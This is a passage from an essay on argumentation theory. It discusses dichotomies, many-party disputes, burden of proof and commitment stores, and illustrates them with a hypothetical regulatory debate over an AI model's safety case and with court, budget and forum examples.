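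Lewiński acknowledges in a footnote that pragma-dialecticians can also reply that their theory, unlike Aristotle's dialectic, already covers disputes over contrary standpoints. They call a dispute "qualitatively multiple" when the second speaker goes beyond doubting the first speaker's standpoint and puts forward an alternative that implies rejecting it. B's reply to A about the flights starts a dispute of this kind. Lewiński responds that two arguers who discuss only two of many contrary standpoints create a false dilemma, and that several parties who defend several such standpoints are in a polylogue.

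The first half of this response goes too far. Two people can compare two flights without supposing that there are no others, and they commit a fallacy only when one of them concludes "so we should buy mine". Pragma-dialectics can already account for this error, since it distinguishes contrary standpoints from contradictory ones. The second half has more force, because recognising that A's and B's standpoints are contrary doesn't tell us what B owes to C, who holds a third standpoint.

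### How arguers make and unmake dichotomies

In *Dichotomies and Types of Debate*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal defines a dichotomy, in the strict sense, as a division of a concept into two parts that exclude each other and together cover the whole of it. He lists dozens of familiar oppositions, such as left and right or theory and practice, and doubts that many of them meet this definition, so he studies what arguers do with them. To "dichotomise" is to stress that two poles are incompatible and that nothing lies between them. To "de-dichotomise" is to show that the opposition is weaker than a contradiction, or to produce an alternative, as Sabahy did by running for president.

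Dascal watched experts de-dichotomise at a neurology congress in Berlin in September 2007. For the most controversial subjects, the organisers set a yes-or-no question and assigned one speaker to each answer. One question was whether to treat patients with a clinically isolated syndrome, a first episode of symptoms that may turn out to be the start of multiple sclerosis. One speaker answered "Start early" and the other "Don't hurry". Both assumed that doctors would treat these patients at some point, so they debated when. Another question was whether an autoimmune mechanism causes multiple sclerosis. Neither speaker denied that patients have autoimmune responses in the brain or spinal cord, and they argued over whether these responses explain the course of the disease.

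The format still had some use, because the speakers found their real disagreement by trying to answer a question that was too simple. Dascal himself says that a dichotomy can sharpen the issues and help people find a solution. It does harm when people hold on to it after finding a better question.

The wording of a question can make this more likely. In *Argumentative Discussion*, Lewiński cites work by the linguists María Biezma and Kyle Rawlins on questions that spell out two alternatives. Such questions presuppose that these alternatives are the only ones, which has a "cornering" effect on the person who has to answer. "Should D release M or keep it locked away?" would put R in this position, since R wants neither an unmonitored release nor a ban.

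### Safe or unsafe

People who discuss D's safety case are likely to shorten its main claim to "M is safe", and K's denial of it to "M is dangerous". In *Two is a Small Number*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (2007) uses "safe" and "unsafe" as an example of a pair that people mistake for contradictories although there are cases in between, a mistake she calls the error of contrariety. If D and K use the shortened claims, refuting one does not prove the other, because M may be neither safe nor dangerous.

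The short version also drops the qualifications. Dascal finds an ancient example of this trick in Plato's *Euthydemus*, where a sophist gets Socrates to agree that he knows some things and is therefore "knowing". If he is knowing, the sophist says, he must know everything. Socrates keeps adding "as far as concerns that particular thing", but the sophist removes it each time. D's full claim covers only novices using M with its safeguards on. Without these qualifications, M could be safe with novices and unsafe with experts, for example. The two options would then overlap, which is another of the six ways Govier thinks a dichotomy can be false.

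One remedy is to set a cut-off. A later paper, *More on Dichotomization* (Govier 2009), gives the example of obesity, which doctors define as a body mass index of 30 or more, so that every adult is either obese or not. R could do the same by ruling that M is safe if novices who use it succeed in no more than 5 per cent of a set of test attacks. "Safe" and "not safe" would then be contradictory, and D and K could argue as two sides over whether M is safe.

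Govier warns, however, that the negative half of such a pair has very little content. She calls this the error of vacuity. By R's definition, M is not safe whether novices succeed in 6 per cent of the attacks or 90 per cent. The label does not distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one, and R cannot use it alone to decide whether to demand monitoring, ask for stronger safeguards or forbid the release. If K argues that D must withhold M because it is not safe, K has moved from the yes-or-no question of whether M is safe to the open question of what to do about M, and has treated withholding as the only answer.

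Govier accepts that contradictory statements exist and that we need them, while Dascal maintains that someone with enough interest in the matter can always break a dichotomy down. The two views are compatible if Dascal means that we can always ask a different question. Once D and K have agreed on what "novice" and "serious help" mean, the claim about novices is either true or false, even if E's tests have not yet shown which. Asking whether M helps experts changes the subject, though perhaps for a good reason.

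A yes-or-no framing is also justified when the decision itself is binary. Govier considers a university committee tasked with improving funding for non-science subjects. History, music and management have little in common, but the committee only needed to know that none of them was a science. She accepts that a two-way division is defensible in such a case, as long as people remember that it is a simplification and that what it leaves out may turn out to matter.

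Whether a yes-or-no question about M is a false dilemma depends on what R has the power to do. If the law lets R only approve or refuse D's application as it stands, R can properly ask each party which of the two it supports. If R may attach conditions, the same question is a false dilemma, because it leaves out the monitored release that R prefers. Even when the choice is binary, the parties can choose the same answer for different reasons. R might refuse the application because it does not include monitoring, and K could not then cite the refusal as support for keeping M off the market.

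## Reducing a many-sided dispute to pairs or camps

If R can only approve or refuse D's application, everyone who writes to R about M ends up on one of two sides, whatever else they believe. An analyst can do the same to any dispute by picking a yes-or-no question and sorting the parties by their answers. The alternative is to keep all the positions and divide the argument into several two-party discussions. Lewiński and Aakhus found both methods in the work of two-party theorists. They think neither is good enough for a polylogue, but both work well in some settings, and courts use something like both.

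### Two camps

People often sort themselves into camps. Lewiński (in Lewiński and Blair) cites studies of group discussion in which members who agreed teamed up and built their arguments together. These joint arguments tend to be more complex and more persuasive than those of individuals. People can also team up to attack, forming what Lewiński calls a collective antagonist. When people have teamed up in these ways, an analyst can accurately treat each team as one party.

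Grouping the parties into camps also makes an argument easier to evaluate. The analyst writes down the claim, collects every objection to it and checks whether the defence answers them. Eveline Feteris applies pragma-dialectics this way to a Dutch murder trial in *What Went Wrong In The Ball-Point Case?* (1998). In May 1991 a 53-year-old woman was found dead at home with a ballpoint pen inside her head, behind one eye. Three years later a psychotherapist told the police that the woman's son had confessed to shooting the pen from a small crossbow. A district court sentenced the son to twelve years in prison in 1995, but an appeal court acquitted him in 1996 after experts for both sides testified that a pen fired into a head this way is always damaged.

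Feteris makes the district court the protagonist, since it had to defend its own decision. The finding that the son had fired the crossbow depended on the therapist's statement, and the court trusted that statement because it was "consistent and convincing". She puts three questions to this reason:

1. Was the statement consistent and convincing? The court did not explain why it thought so.
2. Is that a good reason to trust a statement? Research on witnesses shows that a consistent account can still be false.
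3. Does trust require anything more? Feteris thinks it does, because the therapist was passing on what someone else had told her, and such evidence needs a stricter test.

She concludes that the court needed further reasons. Anyone who disagrees can say which of the three answers they think is wrong, which is a considerable advantage of the method.

The district court's critics also complained that it had not explicitly discussed whether the woman had fallen on the pen by accident. Someone who believes she fell and someone who suspects another killer disagree about how she died, but both would say the court should not convict the son. A court can put them in the same camp because it only has to decide whether the prosecution has proved its case. It still has to consider both of their reasons, since either might create a reasonable doubt. An inquest has to decide how the woman died, so grouping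 them together there would hide the main disagreement.

A newspaper commentary on the war in Kosovo, which Lewiński takes from a 2007 book by van Eemeren and two colleagues, shows the problem with merging several opponents into one. The writer says that hope does not lie in a victory for NATO or the Kosovo Liberation Army, and certainly not in one for Slobodan Milošević. Van Eemeren and his colleagues reconstruct this as an exchange between two parties, which is enough for listing the views the writer rejects. But if a single opponent has to hold all those views, that opponent hopes for victory by both NATO and Milošević, who were at war with each other.

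### Separate discussions before a judge

The second method avoids such impossible opponents because it leaves every position with the party who holds it. Its best-known successful application is to the criminal trial, which involves at least a prosecution, a defence and a judge. Lewiński reports that Feteris analyses a trial as two simultaneous critical discussions, one between the prosecution and the judge and the other between the defence and the judge.

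Three participants form three pairs, but this analysis leaves out the pair that seems to do most of the arguing, the prosecution and the defence. It can do this because they do not have to convince each other, and what they say to each other matters only if it affects the judge. The judge takes part in both remaining discussions, so a witness's answer to the defence can weaken the prosecution's case.

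Feteris describes the judge's work more fully in a study of Dutch civil procedure, where a plaintiff brings a claim against a defendant. The parties to a critical discussion settle the rules, the starting points and the result between themselves. People who are suing each other are unlikely to agree on any of these, so the legal codes supply the rules in advance. In general, a party who relies on facts to claim a legal right has to prove them, but the judge can shift this burden if fairness requires it.

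Feteris calls the judge a supplementary antagonist because the judge has to check whether some legal rule connects the plaintiff's facts with the claim, even if the defendant never appears in court. At the end, the judge decides whether the claim stands and gives reasons, which the losing party can use in an appeal.

Feteris acknowledges how far this departs from the ideal model. In a critical discussion, an argument is acceptable if it satisfies the participants by their own starting points, whereas in court it has to satisfy the law, whether or not the parties are persuaded. So trials are good evidence that an analyst can split an argument among three participants into pairs, provided that an institution has already fixed the question, assigned the burden of proof and appointed someone to decide. Lewiński similarly calls criminal trials a special case that allows, or even enforces, this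 division. A parliament or a public controversy may have none of these arrangements.

### Bonevac and van Rees

In a special issue of the journal *Argumentation*, which grew out of a March 2002 conference in Austin, Texas, theorists debated whether the two-party model is sufficient on its own. The logician Daniel Bonevac contributed *Pragma-dialectics and beyond* (2003). According to Houtlosser's summary in *Bibliografie argumentatietheorie 2003*, Bonevac thinks the critical discussion falls short because an arguer may want to convince several opponents or a whole audience, not just one other party. Bonevac's example is President Clinton, who often had to answer the reservations of his fellow Democrats and the objections of Republicans at the same time, while appealing to voters somewhere between them.

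Bonevac, quoted by Lewiński, says that success in a many-sided discussion may be "more than success against each opponent". A person who defends a position against several opponents at once has to meet constraints that do not appear in any of the separate disputes, so we miss them when we add those disputes together.

Bonevac's claim sounds odd at first, since it is hard to see what could be left to do after answering everyone. A small example helps. Nora wants her friends to spend their one holiday together at a certain hotel. Omar objects that it is too expensive, and she replies that rooms cost only €60 in January. Tess objects that the outdoor pool will be closed, and Nora replies that it opens in May. Both replies are true, and each would settle the matter if Nora were travelling with that friend alone. But they are all going in the same month, and she has not named a month that is both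 cheap and warm enough for the pool. The difference lies in the order of "every" and "one":

- Separate disputes: for every opponent, there is a defence that answers that opponent.
- A joint dispute: there is one defence that answers every opponent.

The second condition implies the first, but Nora meets the first without meeting the second.

Agnès van Rees replied in *Within pragma-dialectics* (2003) that the Amsterdam theory can already deal with this. She argued that one can usefully treat a discussion among many parties as a number of two-party exchanges, which she saw as the main question. She also pointed out that pragma-dialecticians had designed their account of complex argumentation for arguers who may want to convince several opponents at once.

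Complex argumentation is a defence with more than one reason. It has three forms, which Feteris also uses in the ballpoint case. In multiple argumentation, each reason is enough alone. In coordinative argumentation, the reasons support the claim only in combination. In subordinate argumentation, one reason supports another. Nora's defence must be coordinative, because the holiday has to be both affordable and suitable for swimming. The clash between January and May is easy to see once an analyst writes her two reasons side by side as parts of one defence, so Van Rees's reply deals with Nora's case.

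It does so, however, by putting Omar and Tess in the same discussion. Lewiński presses this point with a dilemma. If the several opponents belong to one critical discussion, they are a collective antagonist, and the analyst has not split the dispute. If they belong to separate discussions, each discussion may begin from different starting points, and pragma-dialectics does not require an arguer to be consistent across discussions, so Nora may say January to Omar and May to Tess. It is therefore hard to see how van Rees can have both separate exchanges and a single complex defence that answers everyone.

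The first option is good enough for Omar and Tess, who only have doubts about the hotel. But Bonevac was writing about participants with "mutually incompatible standpoints". If Omar proposes a campsite and Tess a flat, they have to defend their proposals against each other as well as against Nora. A diagram of Nora's reasons can show how well she answers Omar and Tess, but it leaves out their arguments for the campsite and the flat.

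### The prize committee

Lewiński and Aakhus constructed their main example to have this feature. A five-member academic committee has to choose the researcher of the year, and its members support three different candidates. The difficulty, as Aakhus and Lewiński later summed it up, is that two members who both disagree with a third can look like allies even though they also disagree with each other.

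The example is easier to follow with names and some invented figures. Anna and David both oppose Carla's candidate.

| Candidate | Supporters | Papers this year | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Anna, Bruno | 9 | None so far |
| Y | Carla, Elena | 2 | A medical test used in one hospital |
| Z | David | 1 | A water filter used in 300 villages |

Anna says that candidate Y has published too little, and David says that hardly anyone uses Y's work. An analyst who wants to know whether Carla can defend Y may put Anna and David in one camp and check her replies to both objections. But Anna and David support different candidates. Anna's standard counts even more heavily against Z than against Y, and David's counts most heavily against X. If Carla gives up, Anna and David will still have to argue about papers and usefulness, and treating them as one camp hides that argument. Either of the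 other two pairings would also hide a disagreement between the people grouped together.

The other method begins with ten pairs of members. Two pairs agree (Anna with Bruno, and Carla with Elena), and the other eight argue about three pairs of candidates: X and Y, X and Z, and Y and Z. So the analyst needs three discussions, which together cover every disagreement.

Now suppose that Carla tells Anna that a prize should reward research that people can use. By that standard Y beats X, and Anna gives in. Carla then tells David that a prize for researchers should reward publications, and Y beats Z by two papers to one. She has won both discussions, although Y comes second by each standard. She was consistent within each discussion, so only someone who looks at both together can see the fault.

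A defender of the two-party model could require Carla to use the same standards in all three discussions. With this sensible rule, the discussions give a fair picture of the committee's argument. But the rule connects the discussions and is not part of any one of them, so an analyst who adds it has accepted Bonevac's point that the whole has constraints of its own. Lewiński calls the step from isolated pairs to the whole argument suspicious, and Carla's victories are a reason to agree with him.

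They are a weaker reason to give up pairs altogether. Aakhus and Lewiński themselves say that two-party analysis is adequate, and even necessary, for episodes where two parties clash. If Anna and Carla argue about whether one of X's nine papers was only a book review, David's views do not matter. The committee example shows that an analyst needs both pairs and some way of connecting them. Whether the result is called a new model or an extension of the old one matters less.

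### The ten pairs in the dispute over M

Three of the ten pairs in the dispute over M disagree about novices: D and K, D and E, and K and E. Suppose K has also told R that D should withhold M. Then D, R, K and U all disagree with one another about the terms of release, which makes six pairs. D and K are counted twice, so eight pairs have at least one disagreement. The other two pairs are E with R and E with U.

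Sorting the parties into camps by the claim about novices works for some questions but not others. An analyst testing D's defence can group K and E together, because D owes both of them reasons. But an analyst who asks whether "the critics" have proved that M is dangerous gives E a burden of proof that belongs only to K. R and U can be left out of this dispute without loss as long as neither takes a view on novices.

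The terms of release cause more trouble. An analyst can divide four positions into two camps in seven ways (for *n* positions the number is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). Each division goes with a different yes-or-no question, and these are four of them:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should D release M at all? | D, R, U | K |
| Should D release M on the terms D proposes? | D | R, K, U |
| Should there be tighter control than D proposes? | R, K | D, U |
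| Should D release M on some other terms? | R, U | D, K |

All four questions are fair. In the first row, D seems to have broad support and K seems isolated, but in the second, D is alone. In the last, D and K are on the same side, although they contradict each other about novices. The statement that "most parties favour release" is true of the first row but may mislead a reader who wants to know about the second. Dividing the parties into camps is harmless if the question that divides them is the one someone has to decide. It is also harmless if the analyst only wants to check one party's reasons against every objection, as in the two-party reading of the Shell case.

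Splitting the dispute into pairs gives eight discussions, and D takes part in four of them. This preserves every disagreement, including the one between R and U, which the second row of the table does not show. But the eight discussions need some connection, as the committee's three did. Suppose D tells R that monitoring would add little because every user of M gets the same strict safeguards, and then tells U that approved security researchers will get a version with looser ones. Each reply might satisfy the party who hears it, but they cannot both be true, and an analyst who judges the two discussions separately will miss the contradiction.

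The method also discards the two pairs that have no disagreement, although what they tell each other may matter a great deal. Suppose E tells R that novices got past the safeguards in one of every hundred attempts. R accepts this result and now has a better argument for monitoring to use against D and U. An analyst who looks only at disputes will see that R's argument has improved but not why.

To decide whether a discussion between two parties can be analyzed separately, the analyst asks whether any result of it would change what a party could reasonably say in another discussion. If D and E disagree about whether a tester copied down a score correctly, and the score makes no difference to the overall result, they can settle the matter between themselves. A disagreement about whether the testers were really novices can't be separated in this way, because K's denial and R's case for monitoring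 may both depend on who the testers were.

A third arrangement, modelled on Feteris's trials, uses R's power to decide. D, E, K and U each argue before R, so there are four discussions instead of eight. R takes part in all of them and would notice that D had promised the same safeguards to everyone but looser ones to some. This works well for the claim about novices, because R has no view of the claim, can raise objections that K and E have missed, and can use a standard announced in advance to decide whether D has proved it.

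R is less like a judge on the terms of release, because R already wants monitoring. D and U can object to it, but R decides whether their objections succeed. Dutch civil procedure suggests a partial remedy, since a judge there has to give reasons and the losing party can appeal. If R had to publish the case for monitoring, and D or U could take it to an independent tribunal, R would have to defend its position there, and the tribunal could treat R as one party among four. Without such an appeal, R's terms are the only ones not tested in the four discussions.

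## The burden of proof when critics object for opposite reasons

In a two-party argument, the person with the burden of proof has to satisfy only one other party. Bob must give Wilma a reason for saying that Harry was in Dundee, and once she accepts it he has nothing left to defend. D has a harder task in defending M's safeguards, because K says they are too weak and U says they are too strict. A reply that satisfies K may not satisfy U, and may even give U a new objection.

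### The budget debate

Lewiński and Blair disagree about an example of this kind, which Lewiński invented. In it, a European country is close to bankruptcy, and its centre-left minority government wants parliament to pass an austerity budget. The left-wing opposition wants smaller cuts for public workers and higher taxes, especially on the rich. A centre-right party wants deeper cuts and smaller tax rises. The budget will pass if the centre-right party abstains, but the left has too few votes to save it.

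The government opens (turn 1) by saying that the budget is good because it introduces austerity measures. The rest of the argument goes like this:

| Turns | What the left challenges | What the right challenges | How the government replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Why a good budget has to be austere | Whether this budget is austere | To the left: times are hard. To the right: it cuts the public sector and raises taxes |
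| 4–5 | Why it has to be this kind of austerity | Whether it cuts enough jobs | To both: it strikes the best balance between job cuts and tax rises |
| 6–7 | Whether the balance is really the best | The same | To both: the government consulted all the experts, and this is the best it can do |
| 8–9 | Too many cuts and too few tax rises | Too many tax rises and too few cuts | To the right: all public workers take a 5 per cent pay cut, and VAT, a sales tax, rises only a little. To the left: nothing, or else that the cuts are small and the VAT rise is big enough |

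At turn 2 the critics attack different parts of one argument. The right doubts the premise that the budget is austere, while the left doubts that austerity makes a budget good. The government can answer each without affecting what it says to the other. At turn 5 the two discussions become one, because the government now answers both critics with a single claim about balance. Both then ask the same question about that claim and get the same reply. At turn 8 the discussions separate again, since the critics reject the balance for opposite reasons.

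The government's reply to the right at turn 9 is relevant, because the right wanted deeper cuts and feared higher taxes. For the left, it is no answer at all. If the government says nothing else, it has evaded the left's objection. If an analyst counts the reply as addressed to the left too, the left can quote it back, since the government has just admitted that VAT will rise only a little, which is what the left was complaining about. And if the government gives the left a separate reply, saying that the VAT rise is big enough, it risks contradicting itself and losing to both. Lewiński has it answer only the right. At turn 10 the right concedes and abstains, while the left declares that it has won and votes no. (The left and the right also disagree with each other, which will matter for deciding who won overall.)

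The government risks contradicting itself, but it can avoid this. A rise in VAT from 20 to 21 per cent could be both "only a little" and "big enough", if one point brings in the money the government needs. The two replies conflict mainly because the government picks vague words to please whoever is listening. It could instead give both critics the figure and argue that a higher or lower one would be worse. The objections of the left and the right are contraries, so both can be false.

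However, criticism from both sides does not prove that the government has struck the right balance. A ruinously harsh budget would also have critics on both sides if somebody wanted it even harsher.

### Blair's reply

Lewiński concludes that the government's arguments are "both reasonable and fallacious at the same time". They are a good defence against the right, but they evade the burden of proof against the left, which pragma-dialecticians count as a fallacy.

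Stated that way, the puzzle is easy to resolve, because a reply can be relevant to one critic and not to another. *The revolution must continue*, an analysis of political argument in Egypt after Mubarak, allows for this by treating discussions as an analyst's reconstructions. Two discussions are simultaneous if at least one argumentative move plays a role in both and neither discussion is subordinate to the other. On this approach, the government can make a good move in one discussion and leave a gap in the other without contradiction. Lewiński would answer that all this happens in one public debate, where the left hears everything the government says to the right. An analyst still has to decide whether the government should have filled the gap.

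Blair thinks the government did not need to answer both sides. He says it is just as plausible that the government has chosen to argue with the right and ignore the left. The left is then an onlooker, the government has broken no rule of its discussion with the right, and the paradox disappears. He adds that Lewiński could drop the example without loss.

This description would be fair if the government had spoken only to the right from the beginning, but in Lewiński's example it answers the left at turns 3, 5 and 7, and stops only when the left's objection becomes awkward. Bob cannot turn Wilma into an onlooker by falling silent when she asks how far away he was. If he could, anyone could avoid a burden of proof by saying they had stopped arguing with the person who objected.

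The left's membership of the parliament matters too. Blair's minimal conditions for public argument in a group that has to make a decision include a right for members to join the discussion, to vote, or both. Members who may join the discussion must also have opportunities to criticise one another's reasons. A right to criticise doesn't include a right to an answer, but parliaments can create one, and many require ministers to answer members' questions. Where such a rule exists, the government owes the left answers to its questions, though it can still ignore the left in practice.

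Debaters may also have a duty to people who are not arguing. Kock (2007), in *Dialectical Obligations in Political Debate*, holds that politicians debate mainly for the benefit of the legislators and citizens who have to choose between their policies. These choices are difficult because both sides usually have good reasons, which do not cancel out. In his example of a war to remove a tyrant, the tyrant's fall would be a benefit and the deaths would be a harm, however the vote goes. There is no common scale for comparing the two, so each listener has to weigh them personally. Debaters can help by admitting the good reasons on the other side and explaining why they find their own stronger.

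If Kock is correct, Blair's reply fails even where the left isn't entitled to an answer, because the voters need to hear one. Blair comes close to granting this when he says that if factions in a legislature do try to persuade, their intended audience is some or all of the general public. If that is so, the government was not arguing only with the right.

Kock's view also suggests a better turn 9. The government could tell everyone that the pay cut will hurt public workers and the VAT rise will hurt shoppers, and then explain why deeper cuts or higher taxes would hurt more. The left might still vote no, but Kock does not think political debaters can be expected to agree, so the government could still have met its obligation. This is a large change to the two-party model, in which the critic's acceptance shows that the defence has succeeded. It also makes it harder to tell when the government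 has said enough. Lewiński and Aakhus's norm for polylogues, a "contextually adequate contrast of reasons", raises a similar difficulty, since people who disagree about the budget may also disagree about what is adequate.

### Arguing and bargaining

Blair also objects that minority governments mostly negotiate. He recalls that a recent Canadian minority government often won over at least two of the three opposition parties by putting something for each into a bill. He imagines a bill with four measures, where one party likes the first two, another likes the second and fourth, and neither likes the third. Both vote for the bill because they prefer it to an election. The government would have found this combination by asking each party what it needed and offering to add one measure or weaken another.

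Lewiński had ruled out deals by asking the reader to imagine that strong arguments, not concessions, convince the right. So Blair's point does not refute the example, though it raises the question of how often anything like it happens. Blair sensibly recommends historical cases over invented ones.

However, the line between arguing and bargaining is less sharp than the objection requires. Van Laar and Krabbe (2018) argue in *The Role of Argument in Negotiation* that a series of offers and counteroffers contains a series of implicit attempts to persuade. If the government offers the right a 6 per cent pay cut in return for abstaining, it implies that the right would do better to accept than to bring the budget down, and the right can ask why.

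These are reasons for the right to take the deal, but they need not be reasons to think the budget is good. If the right abstains in exchange for a concession, the left's objection is unchanged. Negotiation may explain why the government could safely ignore that objection, but it doesn't show that the government had answered it.

### The collective antagonist

A government with two opponents at least knows who they are. Lewiński's *The Collective Antagonist* (2010) describes an argument that anyone could join, on an internet forum during the American presidential campaign of 2008. Barack Obama had just told a plumber in Ohio that it is good for everybody "when you spread the wealth around". A user called mark wrote that two thirds of the people Obama planned to tax were small businesses, which would have to lay off staff or close. He added that small business was the backbone of the economy,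 and that Obama would raise everyone's taxes by repealing the tax cuts of President Bush. Four people replied to him:

- Gaar said that Obama now claimed he would not repeal the cuts.
- Jenius said that mark had misrepresented the plan, and that a business making that much money should pay more.
- Hollywood asked what percentage of small businesses made a profit of $250,000, the threshold in Obama's plan.
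- Lone Wolf said that the backbone of the country had been heavy industry.

The critics formed a collective antagonist only in that they all attacked mark's argument. Gaar seemed to share mark's low opinion of Obama, Jenius and Hollywood supported Obama, and Lone Wolf opposed both main parties. Lewiński calls their criticism horizontal because each attacked a different part of the argument. In vertical criticism, several people attack the same part, each going deeper than the last.

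Together, the four tested mark's argument more thoroughly than any one of them did, and none had to be especially ingenious. This is an advantage of open forums, but the same openness makes it hard for mark to meet his burden of proof, for at least three reasons.

With more than one critic, mark has more objections to answer, and his answers have to be consistent with one another. Lone Wolf and Jenius can object to his position for opposite reasons, and neither has to explain how both could be right.

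Some objections will also repeat each other. When ten people make the same point in different words and the person defending the claim answers only one of them, the other nine seem unanswered.

Finally, nobody can end the argument, because a collective antagonist of this kind has no one who can accept a defence on behalf of the whole group. If Jenius had conceded, Hollywood and Lone Wolf could have carried on, and a newcomer could have started again the next day. The four discussions in the thread faded out unresolved as people stopped posting.

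Lewiński warns that many critics can overwhelm a strong or even conclusive defence. The thread is not an example of this, since mark's argument had obvious gaps, but it shows how it could happen when a forum has no moderator to record which objections mark has answered.

### Safeguards that are too weak and too strict

D could easily repeat the government's mistake. Suppose D tells everyone that M's safeguards strike the best balance, and K and U both ask why. D has tested M on 1,000 requests for help, 100 from testers playing novice attackers and 900 from testers defending their own systems. M refused 90 requests from each group. D tells K that M refuses 90 per cent of attackers, and tells U that M helps 90 per cent of defenders.

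Both statements are true and consistent, but neither critic has to be satisfied. K can point to the ten attackers who got help, and U can point out that half of the people M refused were defenders.

M's safeguards can be too weak against the ten attackers and too strict for the 90 defenders at the same time, so D can't treat K's objection as evidence against U's, or the reverse. In the budget case, by contrast, the left and the right cannot both be right about public pay, because a budget cannot cut it both too much and too little.

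How good a reply "the best balance" is depends on what D can change. If D can only make M refuse more or less readily, there is a trade-off. A stricter setting might stop 97 attackers and turn away 250 defenders. D can then tell both K and U that the present setting does less harm overall, and explain how it weighs the two kinds of harm. D can even cite U's complaints to K as evidence that stricter safeguards would do harm, although U may then quote D as agreeing that the harm is real. But suppose U proposes that M check whether a user works for the company whose server is being tested. That might stop more attackers and help more defenders. D would then have to tell both critics why it had not done this, because calling the present setting balanced would not answer either of them.

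Blair would reply that D needs only R's approval and may ignore U. That might be right if D had sent its safety case to R in confidence. It may still be right on the narrow claim about novices, because M's refusal to help defenders is no evidence that it helps attackers. U has a better case on the terms of release, particularly if R has promised to consider every response to a public consultation. That promise gives U a right against R, not D, so D would have to answer U only if R passed the objection on and required a reply.

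### Who should get an answer?

The simplest rule is that D must answer everyone. Johnson (1999), in *More on arguers and their dialectical obligations*, starts from a similar rule. He thinks reasonable people will not accept a conclusion until they see how the arguer deals with the objections to it, so the arguer has a prima facie duty (one that holds unless there is a good reason against it) to respond to all of them.

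One such reason is time. According to Johnson, the philosopher John Searle said he would have "time for nothing else" if he responded to everyone who objected to his views. If 2,000 people write to D and each reply takes an hour, one employee will need about a year to answer them. Opponents of the release could delay it for as long as they liked by writing faster than D could answer.

Govier adds that the duty could never end, because every answer is a further argument that people can object to. Johnson replies by distinguishing two phases. While building an argument, the arguer has to deal with objections that the audience can reasonably expect to see covered, such as the standard ones in the field. After presenting it, the arguer has to deal with objections that people actually make. This spares D from having to imagine every possible objection in advance, but it does not stop the regress,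 because D's published answers may draw new objections.

Lewiński suggests that internet forums could slow discussion by allowing new criticisms only after the defender has had a proper chance to address the earlier ones. This would at least give D time to think. But the most serious objection may arrive last, and D could put off answering it by taking a long time over trivial ones.

Another rule is that D only has to answer people with standing. In *Standing Norms in Argumentation*, Stevens (2025) explains that standing norms permit some people, but not others, to do something. If a small child drops litter in the park, someone should tell her to pick it up, but a loose acquaintance of her parents is not the right person. Stevens argues that these norms still partly apply in arguments because they protect things like privacy, autonomy and earned authority. When a student and a professor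 are arguing about the value of marriage, the professor should not bring up the student's own failing marriage, even if it would be instructive, and the student may refuse to discuss it. Theorists usually treat shutting someone out of an issue because of who they are as a fallacy, "poisoning the well", but Stevens thinks it can be legitimate in cases like this.

By the same reasoning, D could refuse to tell K about a tester's medical history, even if illness might have affected the results. But Stevens does not think such norms always prevail, because their weight depends on what they protect in the particular case. Some are unjust, such as a norm that forbids women to question what men say. Her argument therefore doesn't allow D to ignore a proper question about the safeguards just because the person asking is unimportant.

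A rule of standing would save D work if D had to answer only, say, R, E and organisations that R had registered. But it would exclude good objections from everyone else, including well-informed bystanders like Damon. The rule's effect would depend on who granted standing. If D did, it could choose its critics, and U might never have been heard. R would be a safer choice, though R also has a position to defend.

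Under the last of the three rules, D answers each distinct objection once. Johnson distinguishes an objection from the occasions on which people raise it. If Noam Chomsky and W. V. Quine raise the same objection, one response is enough for both. If the 2,000 letters to D contained only 15 distinct objections, D could publish 15 replies and refer later critics to them. This rule handles repetition better than the other two.

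It also creates the problem of deciding which objections are the same. In the budget debate, the left and the right ask the same question at turn 6 and make opposite objections at turn 8. If D grouped K's and U's complaints as "badly adjusted safeguards", it could give one bland reply about balance and claim to have answered both. A reasonable test is whether any reply that fully answered one complaint would also answer the other. K's and U's complaints fail this test, because evidence that M stops nearly all attackers would not answer U's complaint about defenders. R or someone else with less at stake than D should decide which objections belong together.

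Johnson narrows the duty further, to serious objections. An objection is serious if the critic supports it with an argument, it appears to show that the arguer's case is wrong, and it targets a premise the case depends on. Under this rule D would not have to answer many of the letters, but Bob would not have to answer Wilma either, because she only asked how he knew. In pragma-dialectics her question is enough to oblige him to answer. For a safety case, Johnson's condition seems too strict, because D has most of the evidence and K may be unable to argue for a suspicion without seeing that evidence. D should have to answer some questions that come without an argument, at least those about tests that only D can inspect.

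Lewiński mentions a still stricter possible rule for forums, which would let people attack a position only if they can defend a relatively stronger one of their own. This would reduce the burden of proof on mark and D. It would also bar objections from E, who has no position on whether M helps novices, and from anyone who had found a fault in the safeguards but didn't know how to fix it.

The word "once" also creates a problem, because the one reply may be poor. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in detail against the idea of illocutionary forces, roughly the acts that people perform in speaking, such as warning or promising. Searle, who relied on the idea, responded in a footnote that Cohen's conclusion "seems unwarranted". Johnson rightly finds this inadequate. If D answered K like that, K would have to be free to try again. So the rule needs an exception for critics who can say what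 is wrong with the reply, but not for those who only repeat the objection. This exception brings back some of Govier's regress, and R would probably have to set a closing date, even though a good objection might arrive after it.

Despite these drawbacks, the rule of distinct objections suits a dispute with many critics better than the other two rules. It also gives a clear result for the budget debate. At turn 8 the government faced two distinct objections, so it owed two replies, and they had to be compatible because everyone could hear both. It replied well to the right, but it still owed the left a reply, even though the right abstained.

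## Commitments, common ground and statements that do several things at once

If the government had answered the left and the right in private, neither could have compared the answer it received with the one the other received. So in an argument among several parties, it matters who heard a statement as well as who made it. The two-party model can ignore this because each party hears everything the other says.

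### Records for two speakers

Hamblin gave each speaker a commitment store, a running list of statements the other speaker can hold them to. In one of his systems, when Bob says he saw Harry, the statement goes into Bob's store. It also goes into Wilma's, unless she denies it or says she is not committed to it in her next remark. Either can later withdraw a statement from their own store. The stores need not match anyone's beliefs. Bob may privately wonder whether it was Harry, but Wilma can still rely on what he said.

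Treating silence as acceptance is reasonable here because Wilma always has the next turn. If D makes a claim to four people and K speaks next, E, R and U are silent only because it is not their turn. Hamblin knew he was simplifying. In a passage Lewiński quotes, he wrote that in two-person dialogues we can assume speakers direct everything they say to "the other participant".

The Dutch logician Erik Krabbe (1990), in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, divides a commitment into a subject, an object and a bond. When a student hands in a paper, her professor becomes the subject of a commitment whose object is to grade it. Krabbe identifies the bond by what happens if the subject fails, which in this case is that the professor would be doing her job badly. Commitments in argument have the same parts. If D tells R that M gives novices no serious help, D has to defend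 the claim when challenged or risk losing the argument.

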